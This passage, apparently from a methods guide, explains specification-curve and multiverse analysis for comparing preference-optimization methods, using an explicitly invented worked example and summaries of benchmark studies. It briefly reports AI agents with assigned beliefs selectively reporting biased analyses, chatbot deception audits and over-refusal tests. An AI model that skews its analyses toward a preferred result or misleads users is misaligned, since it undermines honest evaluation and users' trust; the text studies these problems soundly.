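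Each option should have a written reason. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) give reasons for the hurricane study in the supplement to *Specification curve analysis*. They include a regression on the logarithm of deaths partly because a well-cited study had used one. They leave out a model designed for data with many zeros partly because only 10% of the storms caused no deaths. The table gives such reasons for method A.

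| Choice | Options | Why they are defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Greedy; temperature 0.7; temperature 1 | Published studies have used all three |
| Template | Training template alone; the same template with a short system message | Some chat software adds a system message and some does not |
| Judge | Four models from different companies | Each one agreed well enough with human labels on development prompts |
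| Length | Raw win rate; length-controlled win rate | Users see the whole answer, but length may hide differences in content |
| Aggregate | Every prompt counts equally; each benchmark counts equally | AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, and neither weighting is more correct |

This gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2, or 96, specifications. The grid excludes seeds because they are a source of chance, not a decision someone could defend. If the team samples several answers per prompt, it averages over them within each specification.

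Some defensible options make no sense together, and the team must remove those combinations. For example, Arena-Hard's style correction already adjusts for length, so a grid that included it should not pair it with a second length correction. All 96 combinations here are valid.

Before looking at any test score, the team freezes the list in a dated public file. The team should also record in it which statistic the joint test will use and how they will treat combinations that fail, such as a judge that returns no usable verdict on very long answers. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that published papers usually omit such failures, and argue that a multiverse analysis should report them.

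### Reading the curve

Each cell in this table averages the gains from four specifications, which differ only in template and aggregate.

| Judge | Raw, greedy | Raw, 0.7 | Raw, 1 | Length-controlled, greedy | Length-controlled, 0.7 | Length-controlled, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Judge 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

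A gain is 0.2 points above its cell's average with the system message and 0.2 below it without. Weighting every prompt equally adds 0.1, and weighting every benchmark equally subtracts 0.1. The four gains averaged in the first cell are therefore 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3.

To draw the specification curve, the team plots all 96 gains from left to right in increasing order. A panel below the curve has 13 rows, one for each option. Each point has marks below it in five of those rows, showing which options produced it.

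The curve runs from −1.3 to 8.3 points, so a paper that used a single specification could have truthfully reported that A was slightly worse than DPO or much better. The median is 2.5 points, but it describes this grid and isn't necessarily the best estimate of the true gain. For example, adding a fifth judge that behaved like Judge 1 would raise the median without any change in the models.

Eighty of the 96 gains (83%) are above zero. This share can change a lot when many results lie close to zero. Omitting the system message lowers the median gain only from 2.7 to 2.3, but the number of positive gains drops from 44 of 48 to 36 of 48.

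The team looks for marks in the panel that cluster at one end. Of the 16 negative gains, 14 come from analyses with length control and 12 from analyses with greedy decoding, and none come from analyses at temperature 1. The 24 highest gains all come from analyses with the raw win rate, and none come from Judge 4.

The next table shows how much each choice affects the gain. The last column is the variance of the options' average gains divided by the variance of all 96 gains. For length, the two averages are 4.33 and 1.08, which have a variance of 2.64. The variance of all 96 gains is 6.34, so length accounts for 42% of it.

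| Choice | Median gain under each option | Gains above zero | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Raw 4.5, controlled 1.0 | 46 and 34 of 48 | 42% |
| Judge | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 24, 22, 18 and 16 of 24 | 26% |
| Decoding | Greedy 0.5, temperature 0.7 1.5, temperature 1 3.5 | 20, 28 and 32 of 32 | 25% |
| Template | With system message 2.7, without 2.3 | 44 and 36 of 48 | Under 1% |
| Aggregate | Equal prompts 2.6, equal benchmarks 2.4 | 40 and 40 of 48 | Under 1% |

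The remaining 7% comes from an interaction between judge and length. Length control lowers the gain by 4 points with Judges 1 to 3, but by only 1 point with Judge 4. The gain with Judge 4 is 4 points below the average of the others on raw win rates and 1 point below on length-controlled ones. Most of this gap therefore seems to arise because long answers influence Judge 4's verdicts less. A team that looked only at the judges' medians might have dismissed Judge 4 as an outlier.

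Even after length control, the median gain depends on decoding. It is −0.5 with greedy decoding and 2.5 at temperature 1, as expected if method A mostly sharpens the model's output distribution.

### Testing all the specifications at once

A lucky set of prompts would raise most of the 96 results together, so 80 of them could be positive by chance. The joint test estimates how often a curve like this would appear if the methods were interchangeable.

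1. For each prompt, flip a coin. On heads, swap the labels "A" and "DPO" on the answers to that prompt, along with their verdicts and lengths.
2. Use the same flip in all 96 specifications, so that the shuffled results stay as closely related as the real ones.
3. Recompute all 96 gains, refitting every length regression, and record a summary of the curve, such as its median.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more with new coin flips.

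If $T$ is the summary for the real curve and $T_s$ is the summary for shuffle $s$ out of $S$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{s : |T_s| \ge |T|\}}{1 + S}$$

where # means the number of shuffles that meet the condition. Suppose the median is at least 2.5 points from zero in 68 of 1,000 shuffles. Then p is 69/1,001, or 0.069, which is suggestive but not significant at the 5% level.

The share of gains with the same sign is a weaker statistic. Suppose at least 83% of the gains share a sign in 352 of the 1,000 shuffles, which gives p = 0.35. Agreement this high is common by chance because the specifications are so similar that most of their gains shift in the same direction.

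Simonsohn and colleagues found the same thing in a real experiment in which researchers sent employers made-up résumés. Applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, but all the specifications agreed often enough in the shuffled data that p was 0.125. The number of significant results was much stronger evidence, because the effect was significant in 85 of the 90 specifications, which gave a p-value below 0.002. For the hurricane names, 425 of 500 shuffled data sets had at least as many significant results as the real data.

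The joint test can remain valid when the separate tests are not. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated five regressions that each gave false positives more than 40% of the time because their assumptions were wrong. The joint test, which used resampling to estimate the results expected by chance alone, gave false positives about 5% of the time.

Label-swapping assumes that the two methods are interchangeable in every respect, including length. If A writes longer answers, a significant result may reflect only that. Swapping also makes the length-controlled gains look more precise than they are. In the real data, A's answers are nearly always longer, so the regression has to extrapolate to equal length. After swapping, A's answers are longer on only about half the prompts, so the regression no longer has to extrapolate. In a simple linear version of the correction, if the average difference in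 length is one standard deviation, the true standard error is about 1.4 times the estimate from the shuffles. For length-controlled claims, a bootstrap over prompts that keeps the real labels is safer. The team can then center the resampled gains on zero to represent the case of no difference.

### Why 96 results are not 96 pieces of evidence

If the signs of the 96 gains were independent coin flips, the chance of at least 80 being positive would be less than one in a billion. The joint test gave much larger p-values, 0.069 and 0.35, because the gains all come from the same prompts and many share answers and verdicts. Short and colleagues warn against treating such results as independent samples, an error known as pseudoreplication.

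Kohli's formula for panels of judges gives a rough idea of how much correlated errors matter. If the errors in the gains have an average pairwise correlation of 0.5, then 96 specifications are equivalent to about two independent ones (96/(1 + 95 × 0.5)). With a standard error of 1.9 points for each gain, the average of all 96 would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent.

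All 96 gains also depend on the same two trained models. Swapping labels within prompts can't detect an unlucky training run, because every swap reuses those models' answers.

To make a claim about the methods, the team has to train each one several times and shuffle the labels of whole runs. The judges should compare every run with a common opponent, because a shuffle may put two of A's runs on opposite sides. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Five runs per method allow 252 assignments, which lowers that minimum to 0.008.

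### Reusing answers and sampling the grid

The 96 specifications need only 12 sets of answers, six per method, because only decoding and template affect the answers. Each of the four judges compares six pairs of sets in both answer orders, which takes 6 × 4 × 1,305 × 2 = 62,640 verdicts. The length and aggregate options reuse these verdicts, so they quadruple the number of specifications with almost no extra computation. Running every specification separately would take 192 sets of answers and 250,560 verdicts.

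Judging would cost $25 at about $0.40 per 1,000 verdicts, which is roughly the average of the prices that Lushtaku and colleagues report. With five training runs per method and a common opponent, it would cost about $250. Training the ten models, at about 19 GPU-hours each, is likely to cost more.

When a grid is too large to run in full, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest drawing specifications at random. A random sample of 24 of the 96 specifications would usually estimate the share above zero to within 13 percentage points. But at these prices, sampling the evaluation choices would save very little.

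Sampling from the grid becomes worthwhile when the grid includes training choices. Three values of β and two learning rates, with five seeds for each of the two methods, would take 60 training runs, or about 1,140 GPU-hours. The team could instead pick two or three of the six training settings at random and run the whole evaluation grid on those models. Linde and colleagues recommend a similar compromise, preregistering a small set of the most important combinations. They add that deciding which combinations are important is itself a researcher degree of freedom.

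### The objection that a multiverse has no clear meaning

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue that researchers must decide what a multiverse is for before they can interpret it. Gelman helped invent the method, which gives the criticism some weight. The paper distinguishes three purposes, each with its own standard for what to include.

Critics can use a multiverse to show that a published result might have come out differently. They may include any analysis the original researchers could plausibly have run, even if the analyses answer slightly different questions.

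Other researchers use a multiverse analysis to persuade readers that their finding is solid, which works only if readers accept the list of specifications. Rohrer and colleagues cite a dispute over teenagers' use of digital technology. Orben and Przybylski used a specification curve to argue that any link with well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues drew a different curve from the same data sets and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

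Researchers who use a multiverse to decide what is true must meet the strictest standard, which is that every specification estimates the same quantity. Otherwise, the spread of results will reflect uncertainty about both the answer and which quantity to estimate. Rohrer and colleagues describe a political science multiverse that found highly variable results. When the sociologist Katrin Auspurg defined one clear quantity to estimate, many of the models no longer made sense, and those models had produced much of the variation.

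The example of method A has the same flaw. Raw and length-controlled win rates measure different things, and the difference between them accounts for 42% of the variance, so the overall median of 2.5 doesn't measure either one.

Drawing two curves of 48 specifications each, one for the answers as written and one for answers at equal length, solves this. For the answers as written, the median gain is 4.5 points and 46 of the 48 gains are positive. At equal length, the median is 1.0 point and 34 are positive. Temperature may also need separate curves if the claim concerns a product that always runs at 0.7. The four judges can stay on one curve because the team uses all of them as substitutes for the same human preferences.

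Short and colleagues build much of this reply into their procedure. Researchers first state their goal, then list the defensible options. To draw a conclusion about a single effect, they then follow a framework by Del Giudice and Gangestad, keeping options that are equivalent for that purpose, excluding clearly non-equivalent ones, and deciding on uncertain ones according to whether the study is exploratory.

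Readers may mistake the share of specifications above zero for a probability. If 83% of them favor method A, that does not make A 83% likely to be better, because the specifications are not a sample from a population of equally credible ones. Rohrer and colleagues discuss an alternative, which is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare it is. This reading is safer but often leaves little to conclude. For method A, it would allow anything from a small loss to a gain of 8 points.

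The objection is weaker when all the specifications give estimates in the same direction. Linde and colleagues reanalyzed a study linking countries' trade with China to their news coverage of China. All 144 of their estimates were positive, although some of the intervals included zero. Readers who weight the specifications differently would still agree on the direction.

Rohrer and colleagues also think the method is worth keeping, as long as people don't take it too seriously. It makes researchers consider how their analysis could have been different, and unlike a correction for multiple tests, it doesn't require a record of every analysis they tried.

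### Whoever picks the grid can pick the answer

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher still has freedom, but it lies in choosing a list of specifications rather than a single one. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman sees no reason to expect people to agree on a multiverse more easily than on a single analysis.

Two people can reasonably justify different sets of specifications and get different results from the same verdicts. Someone who wanted method A to win could leave out greedy decoding, because few chat products use it, and Judge 4, because it disagrees with the other judges. The remaining 48 specifications have a median gain of 4.0, and 46 of the gains are positive. A skeptic could keep only length-controlled win rates, temperatures below 1, and Judge 4, because length affects its verdicts least. Those eight specifications have a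 median gain of −0.5, and two of the gains are positive.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied how this kind of bias arises. They gave AI agents opposing beliefs and had them analyze real data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The researchers didn't tell any agent to reach a particular result, but agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different conclusions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

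Reviewers had trouble spotting the problem. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses. Human experts checked 40 analyses, and for 31 of them at least two of the three reviewers agreed that there was no major error. Miao and colleagues therefore propose an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If a paper on method A reported only the gain of 8.3 points, the m-value of that result in the full grid would be 1/96, or about 0.01. The weakness of an m-value, as of any multiverse, is that it depends on which analyses count as plausible.

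The study supports freezing the list early. In the first round, before the agents saw any results, the two groups' average estimates were nearly identical. The estimates diverged over the later rounds, and the gap widened further when the agents chose a final model. The agents were choosing single analyses, but a team that edits its grid after seeing scores can also let those scores influence its choices.

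Freezing the list of options doesn't help if the team can already guess which ones favor its method, as it often can after months of development. *Simonsohn and colleagues* accept that experts will draw up different lists, but argue that selective reporting is harder to hide with whole families of analyses than with single ones. Dropping Judge 4 from the example removes 24 specifications at once, and a reader may notice the missing judge.

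Outsiders can also help choose the options, since a team working alone can still add or omit specifications selectively. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) sets out a procedure for this. For method A, the team could ask the developers of two rival methods to add options before the freeze, and reject an option only if it fails the peer-review test. The team should also publish the answers, verdicts and code. A reader who objects to Judge 4 or to greedy decoding could then redraw the curve without them in a few minutes.

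## What multiverse analyses of alignment benchmarks have found

The results for method A were invented. Multiverse analyses of real alignment benchmarks are recent and few. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) is the most detailed one on open models. It compared three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) and counted how often changing only the evaluation settings reversed which of two models scored higher.

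They used a grid of four choices and about 295 questions from each of five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | Minimal; with an assigned role; with detailed instructions; with a request to reason step by step |
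| Decoding | Greedy; temperature 0.3; temperature 0.7 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0, 3 or 5 |
| Scoring | Free-form; probability |

In free-form scoring, the model writes an answer and software searches the text for a verdict. In probability scoring, software calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, without generating text, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. Temperature has no effect on this calculation, so probability scoring is used only with greedy decoding. Four of the benchmarks therefore each have 36 free-form and 12 probability specifications, or 48. CrowS-Pairs allows only probability scoring and has 12. With three models, the grid has 3 × (4 × 48 + 12), or 612, cells.

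### The rank-flip rate

For models A and B, let $N_+$ be the number of specifications in which A scores higher, $N_-$ the number in which B does, and $|C|$ the number of all specifications, including ties. The rank-flip rate is

$$\rho_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}$$

This is the share of specifications that contradict the more common result. It can't exceed 0.5, and it is 0 when no specification reverses the order.

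Four of the TruthfulQA specifications make a small example. All of them use greedy decoding and no worked examples.

| Template | Scoring | Order of the models, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Free-form | Yi, Mistral, Qwen |
| Minimal | Probability | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| Detailed | Free-form | Qwen, Yi, Mistral |
| Detailed | Probability | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

Mistral beats Yi in two of the four specifications and loses in the other two, so the pair's rate is 0.5. Qwen beats Mistral in one of the four, and Yi beats Qwen in one, so both of those pairs have a rate of 0.25. With only four specifications, the rate can only be 0, 0.25 or 0.5, so 0.5 is less striking here than it would be in a large grid. More notably, the scoring rule alone determines whether Mistral or Yi wins.

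### Results by benchmark

Each cell below gives the highest rank-flip rate among the three pairs of models, then how many of the six possible orderings occurred. The "core" column leaves out step-by-step prompts and temperature 0.7, which Li and colleagues did not find among the default settings of alignment benchmarks or evaluation software.

| Benchmark | All settings | Core settings | Free-form scoring only | Probability scoring only |
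|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479, 5 | 0.407, 4 | 0.361, 4 | 0, 1 |
| BBQ | 0.438, 4 | 0.407, 3 | 0.250, 3 | 0.083, 2 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354, 5 | 0.444, 4 | 0.361, 5 | 0.417, 3 |
| XSTest | 0.292, 6 | 0.333, 5 | 0.361, 6 | 0.167, 3 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250, 3 | 0, 2 | Not available | 0.250, 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 specifications contradict the more common result for one pair of models. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing among the 48 specifications. Excluding the specifications that use temperature 0.7 eliminates one of these rankings, but all six remain if those that use the step-by-step template are excluded instead.

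Restricting the grid to core settings doesn't always make the results more stable. On ToxiGen and XSTest, doing so raises the highest rate, because the excluded specifications mostly gave the same result as the majority. Which settings count as "core" is also a matter of judgment. Temperature 0.3 is included, although Li and colleagues say that no evaluation package uses it by default. They treat temperature 0.7 as a stress test, but it is a normal setting in preference-optimization papers.

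The number of orderings slightly exaggerates the instability, since a single unusual specification can add a new ordering. Average agreement between rankings is a better summary, and it shows almost as much instability. Kendall's tau measures this agreement and would average 0 for random rankings. Its mean for two specifications drawn from the grid was 0.05 on TruthfulQA, between 0.13 and 0.16 on ToxiGen, BBQ and XSTest, and 0.63 on CrowS-Pairs.

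### How much of this is noise

A rank-flip rate does not measure the size of each lead. If two models were equally good, small random differences would put each ahead about half the time, and the rate would be close to 0.5 even if no specification had much effect. That may explain part of the ToxiGen result, where the models' average scores were 75.7%, 79.8% and 81.1%.

Sampling noise can't explain the change in ranking on TruthfulQA. With the minimal template, Yi led by at least 15 points under free-form scoring but came last under probability scoring. Li and colleagues also repeated the four specifications in the small example on three random subsets of the questions. The orderings stayed the same apart from one tie, and scores typically moved by about 1.5 points. This check is weaker than it sounds because each subset contained 80% of the questions, so any two overlapped heavily.

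In the free-form results, template, decoding and number of examples together explained more of the variance in scores than the choice of model did on three of four benchmarks (34.7% against 9.1% on BBQ). These settings can change the models' order only if they help some models more than others; a template that raises all three scores by ten points leaves the order unchanged. Such interactions between settings and models are part of a further 41–54% of the variance, but this figure also includes interactions between two settings, such as template and decoding, so it doesn't isolate the effects that can reorder the models.

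Errors in the evaluation code can distort results more than any defensible choice. Li and colleagues reran the whole grid after a code audit found eight bugs, including the doubled start token. The worst bug cut off the end of long prompts, including the question the model was supposed to answer. Fixing the bugs moved one score by 51 points. An error like this affects many specifications at once, and a specification curve would show its effect as if it were genuine sensitivity to evaluation choices.

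On some benchmarks, larger models' scores vary less across specifications. Over the four specifications in the small example, Qwen's XSTest scores spanned 35 points at 7 billion parameters and 7 points at 32 billion. On TruthfulQA, however, the span grew from 49 points to 63. Yi's 9- and 34-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

### When the scoring rule changes what is measured

Suppose a question asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Many people have written that they get arthritis, so a language model may assign that sentence a higher probability than the true answer. Probability scoring would then mark the model wrong. The same model may well give the true answer if it writes its own response or sees both options side by side. Both results are valid, because probability scoring measures which sentences the model finds likely, while the other two methods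 measure the answers it gives users.

Averaging over the two TruthfulQA scoring rules would mix different quantities, an objection that Rohrer and colleagues raised against many multiverses. Averaging would give a better estimate if the choice of rule only added noise. When the rules are analyzed separately, all 12 probability specifications rank the models identically, while the 36 free-form specifications produce four orderings. The low agreement on this benchmark therefore comes partly from the difference in what the rules measure and partly from real instability within free-form scoring.

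Evaluators can change the scoring rule without knowing it. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings (greedy decoding, no worked examples, 300 questions and seed 42).

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | Not available | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

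For TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. Inspect AI shows the model lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM uses a joint format that combines the question with its answers. The packages also differ in their chat templates, and each drew its own sample of 300 questions. Sampling different questions would typically shift the gap by about 4 points, far too little to account for 21.7 points. Li and colleagues couldn't divide the rest among prompt, template and scoring without rewriting the tasks inside each package.

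A paper that reports only "TruthfulQA, greedy, zero-shot" omits the evaluation package, which can change the score by 20 points. Evaluating two training methods with the same package makes the comparison fair, but which method wins may still depend on the package.

### A disclosure card and how to game it

Li and colleagues propose that each score come with a "GRID card". The card records every setting, a fingerprint of the model's weights, the score itself, and the lowest, average and highest scores over a named grid of specifications. It also shows how often the model would switch between passing and failing a threshold, and how stable its rank is against a declared list of rivals. It ends with a list of what the evaluator did not vary.

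The pass-or-fail entry is useful because companies and regulators may care more about whether a model meets a threshold than how it ranks. With a pass mark of 50% on TruthfulQA, Mistral passes under 24 of the 48 specifications.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that whoever picks the grid can manipulate the card's results. Using their own data, someone who wanted Mistral to look better than Yi could easily do this by declaring a TruthfulQA grid of the 12 probability specifications. The card would then accurately show Mistral ahead every time and a rank-flip rate of 0. The statement of what was not varied would disclose that the free-form results were missing, but a reader would have to know why they mattered to see the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that an authority other than the claimant should govern any version used for regulation, but they don't say which authority.

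### Audits that vary the judge or the surrounding software

*SafetyRepro* excludes language-model judges, which most preference-optimization papers rely on. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) used one in *ASSERT*, a Microsoft study that audited chatbots for deception, defined as materially misleading statements, whatever the intent. A simulated user held 120 conversations of up to six turns with each system, and a language-model judge decided whether the system had complied with all ten criteria throughout each conversation. The table shows the percentage of compliant conversations.

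| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok 4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

On the same transcripts, GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 18 points with one judge and trails it by 17 with another. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap, but it could easily explain the order when Grok is the judge, since only 4 points separate first from last. Across the three judges, the rank-flip rate is 1/3 for GPT-5.5 against Opus, 1/3 for GPT-5.5 against Grok, and 0 for Opus against Grok.

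Fogliato and colleagues also measured how much results vary when the same setup is run again, which *SafetyRepro* does much less thoroughly. For GPT-5.5 with the GPT-5.5 judge, repeating the conversations gave rates from 82% to 87%. Replacing the simulated user or asking the judge for stricter evidence pushed the rate above 90%. They suggest that decisions should usually not rest on a gap between systems that is smaller than the shift caused by reasonable changes to the audit. This rule is sensible, although the relevant shift is the change in the gap itself.

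*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used specification curves to study scaffolds, the software that wraps a model to give it tools, divide up tasks or check its answers. The study registered its hypotheses in advance and covered six leading models and over 60,000 scored answers. One scaffold, which split each task into sub-questions and combined the results, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. The effect was significant in all 18 specifications of the main curve.

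The result for a second scaffold, in which a critic reviews the first answer, was less stable. The main analysis showed a drop of 0.8 points, small enough to count as practically no change. In a wider, exploratory analysis of 384 specifications, 74% showed a significant improvement. A paper based on one of those specifications could have recommended adding a critic for safety.

Gringras also found that changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended, with a matching change of scoring method, shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points on four of the five benchmarks in that experiment. On a test of whether models flatter the user's opinions, GPT-5.2 came first with multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 with open-ended ones. The change of format may also explain part of the 7.3-point drop, because the scaffold that split up tasks often removed the answer options before passing the question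 on.

### Simulated survey respondents and fairness scores

Social scientists have started using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, warned that a few defensible choices can greatly change how well the simulated answers match human ones. Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied a specification curve to the problem. Their grid of 2,592 cells covers six models and choices such as persona, question framing and temperature. They measured the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans on three questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters.

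The partisan gap had a consistent direction in most results on all three questions (95%, 95% and 83%). The choice of model mattered most on two of the questions, but on gun control question framing mattered more, explaining 16.0% of the variance compared with 6.5% for the model.

On the well-posed questions, however, the simulated gaps were 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the real ones. Agreement across specifications had established the direction of the gaps but could not reveal a bias that all the specifications shared. Crainic and colleagues found the bias by comparing the simulated answers with human ones. A team comparing alignment methods usually has no such reference unless it pays for human labels. Crainic and colleagues also treated the model as one more setting to vary, whereas a comparison of methods is meant to measure the difference between models.

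Multiverse analysis came to machine learning earlier, through research on fairness. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained models on US census data to predict who has public health insurance. They varied nine design choices, such as how to group ages and which algorithm to use, to produce 61,440 versions of the model, and scored each version under 28 evaluation strategies.

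Their fairness measure is based on the largest gaps between racial groups in the true positive rate (the share of insured people the model correctly identifies) and the false positive rate (the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured). The score is the larger of these two gaps, so 0 means both rates are equal across groups and 1 is the worst possible. For 94.5% of the models, changing only the evaluation changed the score by at least 0.9. One model with typical variation scored 0.638 under the default evaluation strategy and 0 under another.

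These swings are larger than anyone should expect in an alignment comparison. Some strategies compare every racial group separately, and the smallest groups are such a tiny fraction of the data that a handful of people can produce an extreme gap. Others leave out small groups, which Simson and colleagues strongly discourage, or test only residents of one city. The grid is therefore a better guide to how far a dishonest evaluator could shift the score than to how much honest evaluators would disagree. It also covers only one model's score, and some of the variation would cancel in a comparison of two models.

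Two of their findings are useful for planning a multiverse analysis of training methods. The best cutoff for turning predictions into decisions depended on how they had split the data, and this interaction explained 31% of the variance in fairness. Varying one choice at a time could have missed it. They also found that a random 1% of the grid was enough to identify the most important choices, though it ranked the minor ones poorly. For language models, even 1% of a grid of 61,440 combinations would still mean training 614 models.

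### The missing multiverse of training methods

*SafetyRepro* tested only finished models from different companies, trained on different data. Its rank-flip rates cannot be applied to DPO and SimPO models trained from the same SFT model, and it is unclear whether the rates would be too high or too low. Two such models usually score closer together, which makes reversals more likely. But they also share most of their training, so a change of template or scoring rule may affect them similarly, which would make reversals less likely.

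As of December 2026, no published study appears to cross several preference-optimization methods with judges, decoding settings and training seeds in one grid. The closest is the online DPO experiment by Oh and colleagues, which varied the model, judge and seed but compared ways of choosing training pairs rather than training methods. They released the code, judge prompts and settings for the whole grid, and another team could reuse much of it to compare methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) does compare training methods (DPO, KTO, ORPO and the reinforcement-learning method PPO). It uses a language model to judge the answers on five separate qualities, which broadens what is measured but doesn't show how the results would change under other specifications.

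Smaller experiments give some idea of what a full grid might show. When Kim and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to sampling on GSM8K, 4 of the 21 pairs of methods changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.62 between the two rankings. The experiment covered only one model, one test and two decoding settings, with no judge and no repeated training, but it is still better evidence about training methods than anything in *SafetyRepro*.

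Cost doesn't fully explain the gap. Four methods with 15 tuning runs and five final seeds each would take 80 training runs, or about 1,520 GPU-hours at the earlier estimate of 19 GPU-hours per run for an 8-billion-parameter model. A machine with eight H100s could finish in about eight days. Scoring the 20 final models at three temperatures with three judges, on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts in both answer orders, would take 469,800 verdicts and cost about $190. Repeating all this from several starting models would be the expensive part. SimPO's lead over DPO varied widely between starting models, so a grid with only one would leave out a choice that may matter as much as the judge.

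## Repeating published preference-optimization results

No published study compares training methods across a grid of judges and seeds, so the best evidence on whether reported gains last comes from replications, which take three forms.

| Kind of repeat | What it keeps from the original | What a different result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring released models | The trained models | The gain depended on how the first team generated or judged the answers |
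| Retraining with the authors' settings | The data, method and settings | The first run was lucky, or an undocumented detail matters |
| New controlled comparison | Only the methods | The gain depended on the original model, data or tuning, or was never there |

Qu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 re-score the SimPO study's models. The result cast doubt on the original scores, but it could not show whether a second SimPO training run would match the first. Retraining with the original settings tests that, but it can also reproduce an unfair comparison. If the original team gave DPO a poor β, anyone who copies their settings will find the same inflated gain. A new comparison that retunes the methods can remove that bias, but it changes so much at once that if the gain disappears, it is hard to tell why.

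### SimPO, trained again

In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu (2026) retrained SimPO as a baseline for their method, UIDPO. UIDPO replaces SimPO's average log-probability with a measure of how smoothly the log-probabilities change from token to token, on the theory that people prefer language that carries information at a steady rate. For the baseline, Li and Xu copied the settings of the best SimPO model that Meng and colleagues had released, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on the rebuilt preference data. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers, as in the original.

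| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, original | 53.7 | 47.5 |
| SimPO, retrained | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| DPO, original | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| UIDPO | 49.0 | 44.8 |

SimPO's raw win rate was almost the same in the new run, and its length-controlled win rate fell by 1.8 points. Li and Xu estimate the error from training and scoring at about ±2.5 points, so the drop could easily be chance. As in the original results, SimPO ties with DPO on the raw rate and leads on the length-controlled rate, but its lead shrank from 5.5 points to 3.7. If 2.5 points is a 95% margin for one model (they don't specify), the margin for a difference between two models is about 3.5 points, only slightly less than the remaining lead. Li and Xu also did not retrain DPO, so the comparison is between a new SimPO run and an old DPO run.

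Li and Xu's other scores come from a different judge, Llama 3.3 70B, so there are no original SimPO scores to compare them with. But they show how a new method can narrowly beat a reproduced baseline. With this judge, UIDPO beat SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 63.2 to 60.8, whereas SimPO scored higher when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Li and Xu had trained UIDPO with seven target margins and scored each one on this same test, but they used only one setting for SimPO. The seven UIDPO scores ranged from 58.6 to 63.2, and four were below SimPO's. On Arena-Hard, SimPO won by 3.9 points, and Li and Xu reasonably describe the two methods as comparable.

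### Twenty DPO variants on school math

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a March 2026 study by Xiaoyi Li, is a controlled comparison that includes 20 versions of the DPO loss. Each was used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five seeds. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the score is accuracy on GSM8K's test problems with greedy decoding. DPO averaged 49.76%. The table shows results for some of the other versions.

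| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Compared with DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | Under 0.0001 |

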